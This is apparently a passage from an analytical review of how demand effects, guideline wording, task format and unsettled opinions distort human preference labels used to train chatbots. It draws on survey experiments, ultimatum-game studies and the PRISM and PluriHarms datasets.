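Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for demand effects in the surveys that political scientists use. They repeated five published experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, recruited from Mechanical Turk and through the survey company Qualtrics. In one experiment, participants read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the other participants.

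Mummolo and Peterson told randomly chosen participants what each experiment was about, sometimes by stating the hypothesis. On average, this didn't change the size of the experimental effects. They then offered some participants money to answer as the researchers expected. This sometimes changed the effects, but they detected no change when they pooled all the experiments.

One of Mummolo and Peterson's explanations is that participants who want to help have trouble working out how. Someone who reads only the free speech article has to work out that other people are reading a different one, what it leaves out, and which answer would support the hypothesis. Telling participants the hypothesis removes some of this difficulty, so indifference to pleasing the researchers probably contributed too. Mummolo and Peterson add that online surveys lack the personal contact through which laboratory researchers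 reveal what results they want.

Annotators don't face this puzzle, because they see both reviews on the screen and only have to guess which one the company prefers. Some also have a lot of personal contact with the researchers, as annotators did in OpenAI's and Anthropic's early projects.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, asked whether a dishonest researcher could use the strong "do us a favor" hint to make a well-known result disappear. They began with 236 undergraduates, who took part online under laboratory-style procedures. In one task, students bid for two lottery tickets, one with a 10% chance of winning $10 and one with a 90% chance. The tickets were worth an average of $1 and $9. People typically overpay for the unlikely win and underpay for the likely one, and these students did too, bidding an average of $1.87 and $6.33.

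A dishonest researcher could try to erase this pattern by asking for lower bids on the first ticket and higher bids on the second. But students asked to bid lower still bid $1.74 for the long shot, and those asked to bid higher bid only $6.11 for the near-certain win. The researchers found similarly small responses in the other tasks and in larger samples from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The requests did not remove or reverse any of the effects expected from earlier research in any of the three groups.

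In the larger online samples, opposite hints did produce an effect where the existing literature predicts none. The task tested whether people choose differently when they can have money today than when the earliest they can have it is tomorrow. Similarly, when annotators like two answers about equally, a small push can decide which one they choose. Such pairs are common in preference data, and a push that always favours gentle answers would add up across thousands of them.

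*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent experiments, which had 2,254 participants recruited through Prolific. The researchers told a randomly chosen group the study's hypothesis and told the other participants nothing about it. The three experiments used a dictator game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes to a social group. Learning the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers were testing, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed participants' behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

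This result is compatible with the finding that weak hints have a small effect. If the three experiments were about the same size, each compared two groups of roughly 375 people, and a difference had to be about 0.14 standard deviations to be statistically significant. De Quidt and colleagues found a difference of 0.13 between groups given opposite hints. A single hint compared with no hint should produce about half of that, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

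### A small average with large exceptions

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, participants' answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). In the bell-curve example, a shift of this size would turn an even split between the two reviews into 58% for the one the researcher favours.

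The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, but the uncertainty about any particular study is much greater because the effects differ so much. The meta-analysis estimates that a new effect would probably fall between -0.46 and 0.89, which corresponds to the favoured review getting between 32% and 81% of the votes.

An average can be small because every effect is small or because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Four studies with effects of 0.80, 0.40, 0 and -0.36 also average 0.21. If the true effects in the meta-analysis follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about a quarter are negative and nearly a fifth are above 0.5. A company needs to know the effect in its own annotation project, and it can learn little about that from an average across 52 psychology studies.

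Economists who have reviewed the evidence are less worried. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited, that good design is normally enough to deal with them, and that bounding them works well when doubts remain. They reached the same conclusion in the same words in a 2024 handbook chapter, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, so it doesn't rest on the experiments from 2025.

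In this literature, good design mostly means keeping participants from learning the hypothesis and giving them little reason to care about it. According to Winichakul and colleagues, economists usually word choices neutrally, show each person only one version of the task, keep decisions anonymous and attach real money to them. Annotation projects do nearly the opposite. The company states in its guidelines what it is looking for, each annotator sees both answers, and the vendor records who chose what. The review's conclusion may well hold for economics experiments without extending to preference labels.

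### Why a shift that cancels in an experiment stays in a label

Most experiments measure a difference between two groups. De Quidt and colleagues break that difference into parts:

observed difference = true difference + demand effect in group 1 - demand effect in group 2

If the wish to please raises both groups' answers equally, the last two terms cancel and the researcher still gets the right result. But they don't always cancel, as one of the paper's examples shows. If people weren't trying to please the researcher, they would give $4 in either of two versions of the dictator game. But they think the researcher wants generosity in one version and selfishness in the other, so they give $5 in the first and nothing in the second, and the researcher reports an effect that doesn't exist.

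Comparing two groups in an experiment cancels out a bias that affects both equally, but preference labels are used without that subtraction. Suppose annotators judge the two reviews of the poem in two versions of the task, one in which the user asks for blunt criticism and one in which the user just asks for comments. Going by their own judgment, 45% would choose the gentle review in the first version and 75% in the second. They also think that the company likes warmth, which raises both figures by 10 percentage points, to 55% and 85%. A researcher studying how much the user's request matters still gets the right answer, 30 points. But the reward model learns from the labels themselves, and in the first version most of them now favor the gentle review, when most should have favored the other one.

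A demand effect can cancel within a single comparison if it favours both answers equally. If annotators guess that the company likes politeness, and the two answers are equally polite, the guess gives neither an advantage. Guesses bias the comparison when they concern a quality in which the answers differ, and a reward model learns how to score that quality from those same comparisons.

This weakens some of the reassuring evidence more than the rest. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between groups, so they would have missed a hint that moved everyone's answers equally. De Quidt and colleagues measured the answers themselves, as did Winichakul and colleagues, whose student participants barely changed their bids. These two studies are direct evidence that a single hint often has little effect on people's answers, at least when the answers are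 sums of money.

### How annotators differ from survey participants

Participants in these experiments read one sentence about what the researchers wanted and finished soon afterwards. Annotators may work on a project for weeks, with written rules, corrections and examples of official answers. Even unreliable cues add up over that time. Suppose an annotator starts with no idea what the company wants and takes each correction to be a 65% reliable sign that it prefers warmth. If the corrections are independent and all point the same way, the annotator will be about 87% sure after three and 96% sure after five.

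Annotators also have more to lose than the participants in these experiments. The Mechanical Turk workers in the de Quidt experiments needed an approval rating above 95% to take part, so they had some reason to keep requesters happy. But according to the 2017 version of the paper, the researchers never rejected anyone's work and believed workers knew that academics rarely do. Data vendors do remove people, and an annotator who fails gold questions may lose weeks of income. The closest parallel in the experiments is the payments Mummolo and Peterson offered for compliance. Their mixed results are a reason not to assume that money always increases compliance, though a one-off survey payment is a weak test of how people respond to the prospect of losing a job.

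Nor were these participants training a chatbot, and people who know that they are training one may answer differently for that reason alone.

Inattention, by contrast, makes people respond less to hints, since they can't act on a cue they haven't noticed. In the 2017 version, de Quidt and colleagues compared participants who could say afterwards what the researchers wanted with those who couldn't. The gap between the strong-hint groups was about one standard deviation among those who could and close to zero among those who couldn't. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked about beliefs after the task, and people who had gone along with the hint may have found it easier to recall. But the panel data show a similar pattern. About 65% of the panel missed an instruction hidden in a paragraph of text, and those who caught it responded significantly more to the hints.

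Annotators who skim the guidelines and click quickly may therefore be less prone to demand effects than conscientious ones, though their labels are worse in other ways. Quality checks remove the skimmers and leave the close readers, who are also the most likely to notice that every official answer is the warmer response. A vendor that gets its annotators to read more carefully could make their labels more accurate on questions of fact but less informative about their own tastes.

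Annotators may also have less reason to resist pleasing the researcher. In most of the economists' tasks, doing so costs the participant money, while an annotator gives up nothing by choosing the gentle review. The evidence is mixed on whether people comply more when they have nothing to lose. De Quidt and colleagues found that people making hypothetical choices responded to hints roughly as much as those playing for real money. In the key-pressing task, however, strong hints had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who earned nothing for their effort as on those who earned a piece rate.

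De Quidt and colleagues add that if an experiment is supposed to represent a workplace, the wish to satisfy the person in charge may be part of what the researcher wants to measure, because real employees have bosses too. The same applies to labels in Coyne's extension role, but not to labels meant to predict what users will like.

### Bounds for the poem

Companies could apply the bounding method to their own labels. De Quidt and colleagues explain that the method, which they used mostly on tasks that ask for an amount, also works for choices between options, where it bounds the share of people who choose each one.

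Suppose a company has vague guidelines, and 57% of its annotators choose the gentle review of the poem. To find out whether most of them really like that review better, the company randomly divides 1,000 annotators into two groups of 500. The first group's instructions end with the sentence "We expect that annotators who read these instructions will choose the gentler review more often than they normally would." The second group's version has "blunter" in place of "gentler". Both sentences can be true, because each refers only to the people who read it.

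In the first group, 62% choose the gentle review, and in the second, 46%. If the method's assumptions hold, the share who would choose it uninfluenced is between 46% and 62%. The company therefore can't rule out that most annotators prefer the blunt review, even though 57% originally chose the gentle one. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gentle review could be anywhere from about 0.5 points ahead to 0.16 points behind. Each percentage could also be off by about four percentage points in either direction by chance.

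If the two groups had come out at 81% and 70%, the majority would have favored the same option in both. The company still wouldn't know the exact size of that majority, but it could train on the result with some confidence that it had identified the preferred option.

A thousand labels is a lot for one poem, so the company could spread the hints over many pairs that differ in warmth and calculate one set of bounds for all of them. It could also repeat a few comparisons at the end of a session with a hint added. De Quidt and colleagues got very similar results when they gave the same people a task first without a hint and then with one, a design that needs far fewer participants.

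The harder problem is the assumption that the hint outweighs everything annotators have already learned. Suppose weeks of feedback have left them fairly sure that the company wants warmth, with a belief of 0.8 on the scale from -1 to +1. A hint towards bluntness that would move someone with no prior belief to -0.5 lowers theirs only to 0.5. They still think the company wants the gentle review, so the 46% includes some votes meant to please it, and the uninfluenced share is below 46%. The company could try the stronger "do us a favor" wording, or give the same test to new annotators who have had no feedback.

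## Experiments that change what annotators are told or asked

Annotators know that an AI will learn from their answers, and knowing this can change what people choose even when nobody says what the AI should learn. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, even though they would earn more by accepting any offer above zero.

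*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports experiments in which roughly 200 to 300 participants each played as responders. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and told the rest nothing about training. People who thought they were training the AI rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from a fairer AI. They kept doing so in a later session, after the researchers told them their choices would no longer train an AI.

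*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments. Participants from Prolific each judged 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. People in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from the offer.

In the first experiment, 110 people expected a later session, with larger bonuses, in which they would face the AI they had trained. Another 103 people were told nothing about training. The published test statistics imply that the training group accepted unfair offers less often, by about 0.36 standard deviations. They may have rejected these offers only to get better ones for themselves later, so the second experiment added a group who knew that their AI would face only other people. This group's acceptance rate was about 0.69 standard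 deviations below the control group's, compared with about 0.62 for people who expected to face the AI themselves.

De Quidt and colleagues found a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between people they had asked for opposite favours. Here, mentioning training had a similar effect, although nobody asked for anything. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. The size of the training effect is also uncertain, since the same condition produced 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.62 in the next.

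Participants also gave up very little money. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might give up less for a fair AI if the stakes were higher.

### Teaching a norm or pleasing the researchers

Participants might have rejected low offers to earn more later, to give the researchers what they seemed to want, or because they thought an AI should be fair. Profit is the least likely of these motives. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which the AI learned how to respond to proposals instead of how to make them, and either the participants or other people would later make proposals to it. An AI that accepts low offers benefits whoever makes them, so participants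 who wanted money should have accepted every offer, both to earn more immediately and to teach the AI to do the same. They still rejected unfair offers.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. That may be right, but people can also act against their own financial interest after careful thought, for instance if they want an AI that refuses bad deals. When the university reported on the 2024 experiments, Kool suggested that participants may not have been thinking about the future, and that the task may simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

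The wish to please is harder to rule out. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers didn't explain how the AI would use people's choices, so it could have been learning either to make fair offers or to keep as much money as possible. Someone who sees an offer of $1 out of $10 next to a picture of a webcam might well guess that the study is about fairness. A participant who wanted to help the researchers build a fair AI would then reject the offer, as would one who wanted a fair AI for its own sake.

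In the later session, people kept rejecting unfair offers even though no AI was there to learn from them, which is somewhat at odds with a wish to please as the explanation. Treiman and colleagues think the behaviour had become a habit. But the same people were still taking part in a study, and some may have wanted to look consistent.

Two newer experiments, reported in *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), let some people choose whether an AI could learn from their choices and whether to read how it would do so. Most agreed to the training, skipped the details, and then behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, so merely knowing about it wasn't enough to change behavior. Those who chose to read the details rejected more unfair offers. They may have cared more about what the AI learned, which would fit the idea that they were teaching it a norm. They may also have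 been more inclined to look for clues to what a researcher wants. Annotators are more like those who read the details, since requesters train them and test them on the guidelines.

The motive matters because a label that teaches a norm does express approval. Suppose Paul enjoys hearing that his poems are lovely, but thinks that a chatbot used by millions of people shouldn't flatter them. If that is why he votes for the blunt review, he is prescribing how chatbots should behave towards everyone, himself included, rather than guessing at the company's standard. Hare thought moral judgements prescribe in this way. Paul's vote is good evidence of what he thinks chatbots should be like, but a company that used it to learn what keeps users coming back would draw the wrong conclusion, because it is poor evidence of which review he would enjoy.

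### Moving choices towards a rule the researchers picked

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of getting people to follow a chosen rule for comparing two options. The options were short routes driven by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin it collects, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Everyone learned these scores first, so all the groups had the same goal.

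One rule is to count the points scored during the route. Another is to measure regret, which is how far the driving falls short of the best possible play. These rules can rank routes differently. Suppose the destination is 10 moves away, each move loses a point, and reaching the destination earns 50. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a one-point coin, for a score of -2. Route B goes three moves towards the destination, for a score of -3, so A wins on points. The best possible total from the start was 50 - 10 = 40. A driver who has taken route B can still reach that total, so B has a regret of 0. After route A, the destination is 13 moves away and the best possible total is -2 + 50 - 13 = 35, so A has a regret of 5.

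| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the calculation, then switched to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Smaller, not statistically significant |

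In the first experiment, the researchers displayed the numbers next to the routes without telling participants to use them, but participants' choices still moved towards the numbers. Participants may have assumed that the researchers had a reason for displaying them, or they may have been glad to be spared the work. An annotation screen that displays a word count or a "safety score" beside each answer could influence annotators in the same way, even if no guideline tells them to use it.

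The training resembled the coaching that some annotators receive. People worked through a detailed example, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of routes. The researchers also changed the question to match the rule, so the result reflects both the training and the new wording. In a different game, about a spaceship, people trained to count points kept doing so, but people trained to calculate regret chose no more in line with regret than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret calculation had worn them out. Untrained people also leaned towards regret already, which left less room for a shift. If tiredness was the reason, annotators who move to a new kind of request may find it easier to keep applying a simple rule, such as marking down emojis, than one that takes work to apply.

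Rewording the question had the weakest effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift towards the intended rule. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places and asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would give credit for where the vehicle happened to end up. The only statistically significant shift was towards regret, a rule that scores the decision regardless of luck. Requesters who reword a question may also change the labels in a way they didn't intend.

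Closer compliance usually led to better reward models, which more often taught a simulated driver to play nearly perfectly. The exception was training people to count points in the original game. They followed the rule more closely than untrained people did, but their choices produced worse reward models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering scores from that kind of choice. A requester therefore can't judge how useful labels will be from compliance alone.

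These participants had no reason to resist the instructions, since hardly anyone has strong feelings about a delivery vehicle's route and the researchers had supplied the goal themselves. The experiments are good evidence that annotators follow labeling instructions when they have no competing preference. Ruth does have strong feelings about reviews of poems, and the results don't show how much training it would take to override those feelings.

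### Guidelines that invite a view and guidelines that impose one

Hate speech is a better test because people bring their own opinions to it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish guidelines that encourage annotators to give their own views from guidelines that tell them to apply a single view. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

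The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
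| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, as the earlier rough formula did. The first group's 73.9% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20 because chance would produce about 67% agreement when roughly four in five labels are the same.

The third group was asked an official-sounding question about criteria, yet its members agreed with one another no more than people giving personal opinions did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. InstructGPT's instruction to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers would have been much like a short definition if OpenAI hadn't added pages of explanation. This evidence suggests that vague guidelines lead to a mixture of private opinions more than to a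 shared guess about what the requester wants, since a shared guess should have raised agreement. But the annotators could also have made different guesses, which would produce the same results.

Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 percentage points. The experiment can't show whether the annotators who received them set aside their own opinions or came to share the guidelines' view of hate speech, because nobody asked them afterwards what they personally felt. Either way, the requester strongly influenced the labels with one set of guidelines and no threat of dismissal.

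Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind of guideline better in general. Like Coyne, they object to projects that never choose between them, because their labels neither capture a range of opinions nor consistently reflect one. They also warn that rules always have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgement.

Requesters usually can't tell afterwards which labels followed a guideline and which were made where no guideline applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record the guideline they relied on, and proposes that they do so for every item. In the poem example, Ruth would mark the gentle review as better under the warmth rule, while an annotator who found no relevant rule would leave the guideline field empty. The empty fields would show the company which judgements its guidelines hadn't settled, but not whether those judgements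 were personal taste or guesses about what the company wanted.

### Asking about a feature or about a rule

Even when rules are clear, labels depend on whether annotators know they are enforcing the rules. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four fictional codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in the meal code. They divided Mechanical Turk crowdworkers into two groups. One group only answered whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The other saw the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified the decision. For each code, twenty people from each group judged each of 2,000 items.

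An item breaks the code if it has any of the three features, so the groups should have produced the same results. But people who knew they were enforcing a rule found fewer violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. They differed significantly on 63% of the meals on which the first group had disagreed most.

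Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations. Knowing that an outfit is for the office might change how strictly people judge bare skin, so the researchers told another group what the judgements were about, without mentioning a rule. This group's answers still differed from those of the people enforcing the rule. Whether people judged the violation before or after the features also made no significant difference, nor did asking about complying with the code instead of breaking it.

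The researchers interpret this as people giving the benefit of the doubt when their decision could hurt someone. Wrongly judging that a dog breaks the rules could make someone lose a pet, a risk that doesn't arise when the question is only whether the dog is large. This motive differs from both a wish to please the requester and simple compliance, since a perfectly compliant annotator would give the same answer to both questions.

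Models trained on the feature labels were harsher than models trained on the other set, and worse at predicting what rule enforcers would decide. The loss in accuracy was about the same as from adding random errors to between 20% and 40% of the training labels.

A chatbot company could run into the same problem. Suppose its guidelines forbid harsh language, and 58% of annotators say that the blunt review of the poem contains some. If the gap were 15 points, only 43% would say that the review breaks the rule. A company that asked whether the review contains harsh language would train its chatbot to avoid such reviews, although most of the same annotators would have allowed this one. The risk is greatest when annotators judge one answer at a time, as DeepMind's crowdworkers did with Sparrow's rules. When annotators compare two answers directly, they may be equally lenient toward both, so the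 leniency wouldn't affect which one they choose.

### One answer at a time or two together

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students from a computer science course judge, in two formats, 720 pairs of real chatbot answers from Anthropic's early data. Each student rated answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same answers in pairs, with the option of having no preference. Two students judged each pair. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately didn't define it.

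A student's ratings of two answers can be converted into a preference for the one that scored higher. These preferences exactly matched the same student's direct comparisons in 60% of cases. In another 28%, the student had a preference in one format but not the other, and in the remaining 12% the preference was reversed. Two different students who compared the same pair directly made the same choice 59% of the time, so by this measure changing the format altered the labels about as often as changing the student did. Agreement was modestly higher for one student across formats than between two students (0.50 against 0.40) under weighted kappa, a measure that counts a reversal as a larger disagreement than a preference against a tie.

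Some of this instability may have nothing to do with format, since people also contradict themselves when nothing has changed, and the students didn't repeat the task in the same format. Still, ratings and side-by-side comparisons measure different things. Ruth might rate two competent reviews a four, then prefer the blunter one when she sees them together. Only the ratings would show whether she liked either review.

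The pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format overlapped by only about a quarter with those that caused it in the other. Requesters who discard disputed pairs, as NVIDIA did, would probably have discarded a largely different set if they had used a different format, though they may think of the discarded pairs as inherently unclear.

The order of questions can also affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets for both hate speech and offensive language. They marked 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second. The share they marked as offensive hardly changed, at 35.4% and 33.8%. Perhaps people who have already called a tweet offensive feel less need to call it hateful too. Asking which review is warmer before asking which is better overall might change the second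 answer in a similar way, and the requester would have no reason to doubt that the result reflected the annotators' preference.

The order in which annotators see items also affects their labels. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators differ over offensive language, lists item order among the factors its analysis leaves out. The same review might seem blunt after ten gentle ones and mild after ten harsh ones. Shuffling the pairs for each annotator should largely average out such effects across a dataset, but they remain in the individual labels.

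### Isolating the wish to please

None of these experiments isolates a demand effect in comparisons of AI answers. Treiman and colleagues changed what people knew about training, but they used a bargaining game and didn't vary what the researchers seemed to want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule openly, so following it was compliance and didn't require guessing what the researchers wanted. Dsouza and Kovatchev used real chatbot answers but varied only the format.

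A more direct test with human annotators could vary both whether their votes will train a chatbot and whether the company has announced that it has no view on bluntness. Anything annotators were told would have to be true, so some groups' votes would have to stay out of training. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) uses a similar design with language models, combining three arrangements of the questions, two ways of presenting tweets, and the presence or absence of a confidence question to make twelve versions of one labelling task.

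Suppose the annotators are all like Ruth in the earlier model, with +1 for approval of the blunt review, -2 for the guess about the company and a weight of 0.5 on each. If they are told that a chatbot will learn from them, they might double the weight on their own approval to teach it a norm, or double the weight on their guess to please the company. The table shows the share who would choose the blunt review in each case, assuming everyone believes the announcement.

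| | Company's wishes unstated | Company says it has no view |
|---|---|---|
| Votes won't train a chatbot | 38% | 62% |
| Votes will train one, and approval counts double | 50% | 73% |
| Votes will train one, and the guess counts double | 18% | 62% |

Both motives lead people to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but in this experiment they push votes in opposite directions when the company's wishes are unstated. The researcher would need to find annotators whose own taste conflicts with their guess about what the company wants, perhaps through an anonymous survey run by someone else some weeks earlier. With one vote per person, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 38% to 50% would require about 260 people in each group, and the same chance of detecting a fall from 38% to 18% would require about 80.

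## Repeated and hurried labels in preference datasets

Some existing datasets can also be used to check labels without a new experiment, because they include the same person's ratings of the same item more than once. A settled preference should produce roughly the same rating each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, searched two public datasets for people who contradicted themselves. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

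### Answers without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues explain such cases with two ideas from social science. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many of their answers, which he called non-attitudes, were close to random. People with no opinion still give an answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Much like these respondents, an annotator who has to rate a greeting must answer without having an opinion.

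The second idea is the constructed preference, from the psychologist Paul Slovic. People often have no stored preference and build one when asked, out of whatever seems relevant at the time. This helps explain why people may choose A over B but then score B higher on a numerical scale. The political scientist John Zaller gives a related account, in which people hold many considerations and sample from them. Suppose Ruth has ten thoughts about the two reviews of the poem, seven of which favour the blunt one, and she votes according to whichever comes to mind first. Her votes on two different days will agree only 58% of the time, even though her ten thoughts haven't changed.

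A constructed preference still contains some information about the answers, and better questions might draw out more of it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because they contain no such information. Letting annotators say "don't know" could help avoid collecting non-attitudes, and in surveys this option changes the results dramatically. But Eckman and colleagues cite a labelling experiment in which fewer than 3% of annotators used it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same.

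### Finding people who contradict themselves

The first dataset, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers at each turn. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so these scores should reflect their approval more closely than most preference labels do.

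The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific used their own values to rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. A language model had written the requests, and the researchers deliberately selected many borderline ones. Because participants rated requests rather than AI answers, the ratings are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

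Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns each message into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is more than about one standard deviation of the usual shifts in a person's ratings.

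| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 14 (100%) |
| Annotators with at least one inconsistent pair | 103 (26.6%) | 91 (91%) |
| Average gap between scores in those pairs | 34 points | 42 points |

The 100% figure is less alarming than it looks, because nearly every PluriHarms annotator rated both requests in a pair, and a pair seems to count as inconsistent if any one of them gave the two requests scores 15 points apart. Some paired requests also differ in substance. In one pair, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details the school keeps. In a later analysis, the researchers treat a gap of more than 15 points on this pair as correct if the second request gets the higher score.

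The 19.9% for PRISM also overstates self-contradiction, because the software compared the users' messages and not the chatbots' answers. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, participants were scoring different answers, so a difference in scores would not be a contradiction.

Figures like these also depend on how researchers average them. Suppose two annotators each rate two similar pairs and contradict themselves on one, while a third rates 96 pairs and does so on six. Pooling all 100 pairs gives a rate of 8%, but the annotators' individual rates are 50%, 50% and about 6%, with a median of 50%. The median is higher because it counts each annotator equally, regardless of how many pairs they rated. In the PRISM sample, the median is lower than the pooled rate. The percentages in the table imply 683 pairs from about 390 people, and the median rate is zero because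 nearly three-quarters of these people had no inconsistent pair.

### The 44 identical items

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 PRISM cases in which the message, the answer and the model were all the same. They sorted these by hand, considering what the message was about, how good the answer was, how the scores differed, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference.

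| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | The reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | An answer that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

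An annotator could find the answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next. But repeating the user's message is plainly a failure, so the annotator who rated that response 47 had probably not read it properly.

The 57% is 25 of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores were far apart, so it is not the share of all preference labels with no opinion behind them. Those 25 cases would be 2.4% of the total if people had rated another 1,000 identical items consistently, and 25% if they had rated only 56 others consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. A search for repeats will also find many items that nobody cares about, because the messages people are most likely to send twice are greetings and thanks, which account for 18 of the 44 cases.

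Some of the repeats may come from a single screen, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings on different occasions. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model at once, and a model thanked for its advice could easily produce the same polite reply twice. A participant who saw two identical replies might rate them differently because the task seemed to call for a winner, or might move only one slider. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. The data are public, so other researchers could check how many of the 44 come from a single screen.

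### Rewording a dangerous request

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar requests. They judged three of these pairs to differ only in wording. On those three, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

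These two requests may not be equivalent. The first sounds like sabotage, while the second could come from a reckless operator who wants more electricity. Annotators rated the second about 15 points lower on average, so many may have seen a real difference. Two requests about finding weaknesses in software provide stronger evidence. One mentions a security researcher and the other a student of security testing. Their average ratings were 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart.

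Careless clicking could produce the same pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that those who remained could tell clearly harmless requests from clearly harmful ones. The third equivalent pair, two innocuous questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, offers some support for this reply. Only 5% of annotators scored those questions more than 30 points apart, and the figure should have been much higher if people were clicking at random on a fifth of all requests. But the comparison favors the reply, because nearly everyone rated these questions close to zero, while a rating in the middle of the scale can drift in either direction.

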